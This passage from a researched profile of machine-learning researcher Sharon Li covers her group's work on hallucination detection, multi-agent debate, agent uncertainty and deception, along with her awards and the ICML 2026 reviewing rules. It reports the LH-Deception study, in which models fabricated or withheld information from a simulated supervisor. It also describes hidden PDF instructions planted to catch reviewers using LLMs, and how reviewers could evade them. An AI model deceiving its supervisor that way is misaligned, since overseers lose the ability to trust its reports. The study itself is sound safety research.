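which is high for answers far from the centre along the top $k$ directions. The method assumes that true answers cluster near the centre and false ones lie farther out. It provisionally labels answers above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as true. Some of these labels are wrong, but they are good enough to train a small two-layer network, which then rates new answers. Several rival methods need ten sampled answers per question, while HaloScope needs one.

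The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-chat. Perplexity, the nearest equivalent of softmax confidence, measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words it generated.

| Question set | Perplexity | Best rival | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.77% | 67.95% | 78.64% |
| TriviaQA | 72.13% | 75.96% | 77.40% |
| CoQA | 69.45% | 74.70% | 76.42% |
| TyDiQA-GP | 78.45% | 80.38% | 94.04% |

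TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier trained on the correct labels reached 81.04% on it, only 2.4 points higher than HaloScope, which worked without those labels. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the two largest datasets, HaloScope scored less than two points above the best competing method.

The method still needs some labels, because Du and colleagues used 100 held-out questions per set to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. To judge whether an answer was true, they had a program compare it with a reference answer, which can penalise correct answers in unusual words. They tested only LLaMA-2 and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters, released in 2022 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Outsiders cannot run the method on closed models because it needs their internal activations.

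*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) has chapters on both the image method and HaloScope. The HaloScope chapter ends with a version of the OOD problem, leaving open how to keep the hallucination detector accurate when new questions differ from the pool.

Models that answer questions about pictures can also go wrong by guessing from the wording of the question. In 2026, Seongheon Park, Li and others addressed this with VAUQ, a score that measures how much a model's uncertainty falls when it is given the image.

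### Debate or Vote

Several copies of a model can also catch errors by checking one another. In multi-agent debate, each copy answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a majority vote usually decides the final answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to measure how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote.

They gave each question to five copies of the same model and took a vote on the first answers, before any copy had seen another's. They then let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds and took a second vote. The difference in accuracy between the two votes is the effect of the debate. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

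| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every copy reads all answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, every copy reads all answers | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each copy reads only some answers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central copy combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The averages make debate look somewhat worse than it was. For Qwen, the gap comes largely from arithmetic, where the plain vote scored 99% and the full debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. Without arithmetic, the vote and the two-round full debate tie at about 73% for Qwen, while the vote stays ahead by about 2.5 points for Llama. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate added nothing to a vote than that it did harm.

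Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of debate. Each copy holds a weight for every possible answer, and the larger an answer's weight, the likelier the copy is to give it. Whenever the copy reads an answer from the group, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose its weights add up to $W$, its chance of answering correctly is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers from copies that are on average as accurate as itself. About $np$ of those answers will be correct, so its expected chance after the round is

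$$\frac{Wp+np}{W+n}=p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A debate may move copies toward the right answer one time and away from it the next, but on average a copy ends up no more accurate than it began. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round.

Voting helps because it magnifies a small advantage. If five independent copies of a model are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote becomes almost certain to succeed as the number of copies grows, provided the copies are independent and the right answer is the most probable one. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can lock in wrong answers when models tend to make the same mistakes.

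Under the martingale argument, debate could help if correct answers carried more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing any copy once it had answered correctly, which raised five-round accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are correct. Two usable variants, which pull copies towards the previous round's majority, brought Qwen's two-round average to about 76.3%, just short of the plain vote.

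The pattern held on two benchmarks for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics, for example, the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%. But debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

Later papers mostly accept the martingale as a baseline and look for conditions under which it fails. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves accuracy on average if copies give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar gain when training makes a model's criticism of the answers it reads point towards the correct one. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the gain depends on how many of the first proposals are correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided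 Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theorem by Hu and others, which uses different assumptions and shows that debate can beat voting. The finding of Choi and colleagues is best read as applying to plain debate between similar models.

In a 2026 paper in the ACL Anthology, Choi, Zhu and Li questioned their own earlier assumption that a copy of a model gives every answer equal weight. They report that models often defer to their peers' answers and, less often, favor their own earlier answer. Removing the labels that show who wrote each answer reduces both tendencies. Choi and Li also extended voting to summaries and computer code, where two answers rarely match word for word. Their method, ModeX, groups similar texts and picks a representative text from the largest group.

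### Deception over long projects

In *LH-Deception* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues, with Li as last author, built a simulated workplace to measure how often language models mislead a supervisor during a long project. One model works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from market estimates to a launch plan. Another plays the supervisor, who gives feedback and keeps a running score of trust. Random events add pressure. In one, investors threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks. Afterwards, a separate model audits the whole record and flags exchanges in which the first model invented information, withheld it or made it vague.

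The team tested eleven models released between November 2024 and August 2025, running each one 20 times. The auditor flagged 21.4% of exchanges as deceptive for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate, and 63.7% for GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, 79.3%. The August version, V3.1, had a rate of 33.5%, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released the same month, reached 76.1%, so newer models were not reliably more honest. Fabrication was the most common form of deception.

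Xu and colleagues studied how pressure affects deception in DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o. Both models deceived more as events became more pressing, but GPT-4o's rate fell at the highest level of pressure, where its responses often included statements about being honest and reliable.

Xu and colleagues argue that short tests miss much of this behaviour. They note that GPT-4o had a deception rate of only 29.3% on an earlier benchmark, but that benchmark also used different tasks. In a fairer comparison, based on their own records, the auditor found 7.1% more cases when it read the full history than when it judged only the step after each event. Most cases were therefore visible without the full history.

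The flagged rate also doesn't directly measure intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, kept citing documents incorrectly after repeated warnings while stating that it had accepted the rule. A supervisor would be misled either way, but the record alone doesn't show whether the model was lying or failing to notice its mistake. The study predates the models of 2026, and such figures can go out of date quickly, as the drop between two DeepSeek versions five months apart shows.

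### Uncertainty over a sequence of actions

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Most methods for language models handle a single question and answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need a different approach. Li is the last of its eleven authors and one of its two contacts. The paper appeared at the main ACL conference in 2026.

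An agent that books flights, for example, may start out unsure of the traveller's dates and budget, but it can become more certain by asking or by checking a database. If it guesses instead, any mistake carries over into later steps and may end in a booking that is expensive to undo. Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model, because the agent cannot know in advance what the traveller will say or what the database will return.

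The framework represents a task as a chain of turns. At turn $i$ the agent takes an action $A_i$ and receives an observation $O_i$, such as a user's reply or the output of a tool. The state $E_i$ contains the record so far and the contents of the system's database. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty $U$, the total over $T$ turns is

$$U(\mathcal F_{\le T})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\right]$$

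where $E_0$ is the task and $O_0$ the user's first request. Most single-answer methods estimate only one piece of this sum, the uncertainty of the first action given the question. A good estimate should on average give successful runs a lower total than failed ones.

Asking the user a question adds uncertainty to the sum because the agent cannot predict the reply, even if the reply makes every later action safer. The benefit appears only as smaller terms in later turns. Oh and colleagues want future estimates to account for what an agent learns by gathering information, and they sketch one possible model for this.

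They tried three existing measures on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The table shows each measure's AUROC for predicting whether a run would succeed, where 50% is chance.

| Model and setting | Tasks solved | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 59.7% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 68.5% |
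| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 46.9% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 58.0% |

Only GPT-4.1 in the telecom setting showed a statistically significant correlation between uncertainty and outcome. Kimi-K2.5 solved nearly all its telecom tasks, so its scores there are based on very few failures. Averaging uncertainty over the turns was also misleading. In telecom, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones.

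Each measure has practical drawbacks too. Token probabilities are unavailable for many leading models, and asking a model how confident it is has little theoretical basis. Comparing repeated runs, another common approach, takes too much computation when each run is long. An agent's probabilities also predict a user's replies poorly, because they differed markedly from those of the model that simulated the user. Better methods will be hard to test, because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed evaluate every turn.

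High uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent does not know what to do or that several actions would be equally good, and current measures cannot distinguish the two. The framework covers only a single agent within one task, and not yet groups of agents or agents that keep learning between tasks. Oh and colleagues also say that the framework may not suit settings where tools or users supply false information.

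By August 2026 other researchers were also working on uncertainty quantification for LLM agents. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) presents a new method and tests it on τ²-bench and two other agent benchmarks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) credit Li's group with the first general formulation of the problem, but point out that the group's categories don't cover when an agent should abstain or hand over to a person.

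Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the run has a 60% chance of being free of error when errors are independent, but a 95% chance when they always occur together. In tests on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, they found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline based only on the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

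## Honors, funding, public statements and ICML 2026

### Awards and tenure

Li received most of her main awards while out-of-distribution detection was her chief subject. Forbes put her on its 30 Under 30 list for science in 2020, the year she joined Wisconsin. At the end of 2022, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave her a Young Investigator award. Li gives the project's title as "Human-Aligned Learning in the Open World" on an older version of her homepage.

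In June 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, gave Li a CAREER award, its grant for untenured faculty who combine research with teaching. In September 2023, MIT Technology Review included her on its list of 35 innovators under 35 and named her Innovator of the Year. According to the magazine's *As AI models are released into the wild* (2023), the title was new that year, so Li was the first to hold it.

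Li won a 2025 Sloan Fellowship, which goes to early-career scientists in the United States and Canada for creativity and research achievement. Robey (2025), in *Sharon Li receives 2025 Sloan Fellowship*, reports that the foundation chose 126 fellows from more than 1,000 nominees. Each fellow receives $75,000 over two years to spend flexibly on research. Li was granted tenure in July 2025, five years after she arrived in Madison. UW–Madison (2025) lists her among 23 members of its College of Letters & Science who received tenure.

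Two of Li's papers also won conference honors in 2022. The NeurIPS paper, on when detection is learnable, won an Outstanding Paper Award, and PiCO received an honorable mention at ICLR. PiCO is about training a classifier with ambiguous labels, where each picture comes with several candidate labels and only one is right. A photograph of a husky, for instance, might carry the labels "husky" and "malamute". Li labels the ICLR honor correctly in her full list of honors, but she writes on her current homepage that her group's research won the Outstanding Paper Award at both conferences, and the university repeats that claim in its tenure notice.

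### Press claims

Some accounts of Li's career overstate her part in the field, which she did not found: the softmax baseline is older than ODIN.

In its 2023 profile of Li, MIT Technology Review wrote that Google "has since set up a dedicated team" to build OOD detection into its products. The profile cites no source for this, and Google is not known to have confirmed it. In February 2025, Shanghai Jiao Tong University went further and wrote that Li's work had inspired Google to form the team, though the magazine had said only that the team came later. Li received research awards from Google in 2021 and 2025, which suggests that the company was interested in her work, but not that such a team exists.

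UW–Madison's magazine reported in spring 2024 that the error rate on a simple image task had dropped from 50% to less than 5% since Li began her research. The article doesn't name the test, but its figures are close to the energy paper's CIFAR-10 averages for the softmax baseline and for a network fine-tuned on outliers. If they come from that paper, they describe progress on tiny images with the help of extra training data. Near-OOD images remain much harder to detect.

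### Grants for safety research

Li's CAREER project is titled "Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild". UW–Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* describes three aims. The first is to train models to recognise unknown inputs once they are in use, which Li calls "strong safety". The second is to help models learn new classes as they appear, with as little human labelling as possible. The third is to understand how a model's accuracy and safety change over a long period of use. The first two aims complement each other, since a medical system that flags an unfamiliar disease becomes more useful if doctors can then teach it that disease from a few cases.

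A second NSF grant comes from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme the agency runs with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, including "Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild" at Wisconsin. The announcement doesn't include the size of each grant or the investigators' names, but the title slide for a presentation at an NSF workshop on 26 February 2025 lists Li as principal investigator and her frequent co-author Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu as co-principal investigator (Li and Zhu, 2025).

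The project has three parts. The first is about learning from a fixed collection of "wild" data, the unlabelled inputs a model receives in use. The second is about learning from such data as it arrives, so that the model's criteria for what is safe can change with its surroundings. The third extends this work to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. NSF barred the philanthropic partners' employees from taking part in proposals, even as unfunded collaborators.

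Schmidt Sciences funds Li's work on confidence guarantees for language models through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which is listed as AI Safety Science on an earlier version of the funder's page. Neither version includes an amount. Li has also reported funding from the Office of Naval Research for out-of-distribution detection (2023) and from the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (2022). Google, Facebook, Amazon, JP Morgan and American Family Insurance have also given her research awards.

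### Public statements on AI safety

Li has made much the same public argument since 2021: AI systems should recognize what they don't know, but do not. In an October 2021 essay for the Wisconsin State Journal, she wrote that a system trusted with decisions must be aware of its limits and able to communicate them. Her example was an object detector, trained on data for self-driving cars, that confidently mislabeled a helicopter and a cow. In an interview before a university livestream, published without a year in the Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Deep Learning*, she asked the audience to consider what AI "cannot do yet" as well as what it can.

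In spring 2024, Li told UW–Madison's magazine that a model should abstain when it meets something it doesn't know, and that the industry was not investing enough in exploring its models' blind spots. As an example of the danger, she cited a driver who died when his car's autopilot failed to recognise a tractor-trailer crossing the road.

In the same interview she called for companies to be more open about their training data and how they check its accuracy, partly because text from the internet contains misinformation that a model can learn. She also said that secrecy about the data makes it harder for researchers to determine what a model doesn't know. Academics may have the time to study how systems fail, which she sees as an advantage of university research, but they cannot examine a closed model's training data or the internal activations that a detector such as HaloScope needs.

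At the NSF workshop in February 2025, Li and Zhu argued that safety should be a "built-in objective" of machine learning and "not an afterthought or add-on". One slide showed a report of a Tesla that nearly ran into a train, along with an example of a model trained on driving data labelling an unknown object as a billboard with 95% confidence. In Robey's article about the Sloan Fellowship, Li said that her ultimate goal was to help build systems "that are both powerful and reliable" for settings such as healthcare and scientific discovery.

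The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has published a statement by Li on why she cares about "AI existential safety". The term usually refers to preventing AI from causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but Li writes about reliability in deployment. She warns that treating an unfamiliar input as a known class "can be catastrophic", but the harm in her example, again a medical system faced with a new disease, is a wrong treatment. The applications she lists are content services, self-driving cars, financial risk management and diagnosis. She doesn't discuss systems that pursue goals of their own or escape human control.

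The statement is undated but may well come from around 2021, since it describes Li as an assistant professor and some of its sentences closely resemble her essay from that year. It is therefore weak evidence of her current views, especially because her group has since studied deception by language models. In her later remarks quoted here and the ICML posts she co-signed, Li takes no position on catastrophic risk from advanced AI or on government regulation.

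### Two rules for reviewers at ICML 2026

Li helped write one set of rules on the use of AI as one of four program chairs of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Seoul in July. Program chairs oversee the selection of papers. The other three were Alekh Agarwal, Miroslav Dudík and Martin Jaggi. The four announced their decisions in joint posts that do not identify Li's individual contribution.

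The conference had more than 24,000 papers to assess and some 17,000 reviewers, many of them authors of competing submissions. For each submission, authors had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer". Reviewers had begun to use language models in their reviews, and researchers disagreed sharply about whether they should. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two anonymous surveys of past reviewers that the organisers ran in November 2025. The first offered a choice between limited and broader use of language models. After several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option, the organisers ran a second survey that included one.

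Only 74 of the 500 people they contacted answered the second survey, so its percentages are rough. About 40% strongly preferred a ban when acting as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred permission. As authors, about half wanted to require that their papers go to reviewers who used no language model. The chairs concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community, and they adopted two:

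| | Policy A (conservative) | Policy B (permissive) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the paper and related work | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Polishing the reviewer's own text | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Asking for strengths, weaknesses or key points | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Outlining or writing the review | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Under Policy B, reviewers could give a submission only to a service that did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, but if they did, any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it. The organisers matched papers and reviewers accordingly.

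The chairs hesitated most over letting reviewers use a model to polish their wording, because some tools for detecting machine-written text could then no longer show that a reviewer had broken the rules. They allowed it since about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model that way, and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them.

The two policies came with other measures against overload and abuse. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), the four chairs targeted "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers by one author with small variations on a theme. Authors had to cite and discuss their own related submissions. The chairs also warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected.

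### Hidden instructions and 497 rejected papers

The organisers enforced Policy A by hiding an instruction in the PDF of every submission. People could not see it, but a language model given the file would read that it should include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers picked the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, which makes about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer working unaided would be extremely unlikely to use both. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had found the hidden instruction and was reporting it.

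*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted the rest of their reviews.

They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These belonged to the 398 of the 506 reviewers who were serving as reciprocal reviewers for active submissions. The first version of the post wrongly linked the papers to all 506, and the chairs corrected it on 26 March 2026. Because the penalty applied to the whole paper, co-authors could lose a submission over a review they had not written.

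One researcher predicted that the punishment would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and that they would avoid the policy banning AI, according to Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a digest of a report in *Nature*. Other researchers supported the rejections and wanted more conferences to do the same.

NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, drew further criticism when it used hidden instructions later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Auer saw the instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted them to manipulate the review. Sara Atito of the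 University of Surrey said the method leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and puts too much blame on reviewers.

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the approach at the conference. In their post, Shah and the program chairs stressed that every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. They also said they were judging only the breach of an agreement, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. These answers deal well with the worry about false accusations but not with whether innocent co-authors should share the penalty, although the chairs had warned group leaders before submission that they could lose papers over other people's misconduct.

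The method kept the risk of false accusations low but missed many violations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly catches careless reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the form. A reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the text, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Models also did not always follow the instruction, though most did so more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests.

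*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey taken after the conference, in which 22.5% of responding Policy A reviewers admitted using a language model. This suggests that the method missed many users, because the 506 flagged reviewers would match that share only if about 2,250 of the conference's 17,000 reviewers were under Policy A. However, the survey drew only 1,486 responses and counted minor uses that hidden instructions would never reveal. Among respondents under the permissive Policy B, 36.5% reported at least one use that it forbade.

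The organisers had also assigned the two policies at random to some papers and reviewers, which allowed a direct comparison. Reviews under Policy B were 5.5% to 7% longer, but the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. This comparison measures the effect of the rules, not of actual language model use. So many people in both groups broke the rules that the groups may have worked much more similarly than the organisers intended.
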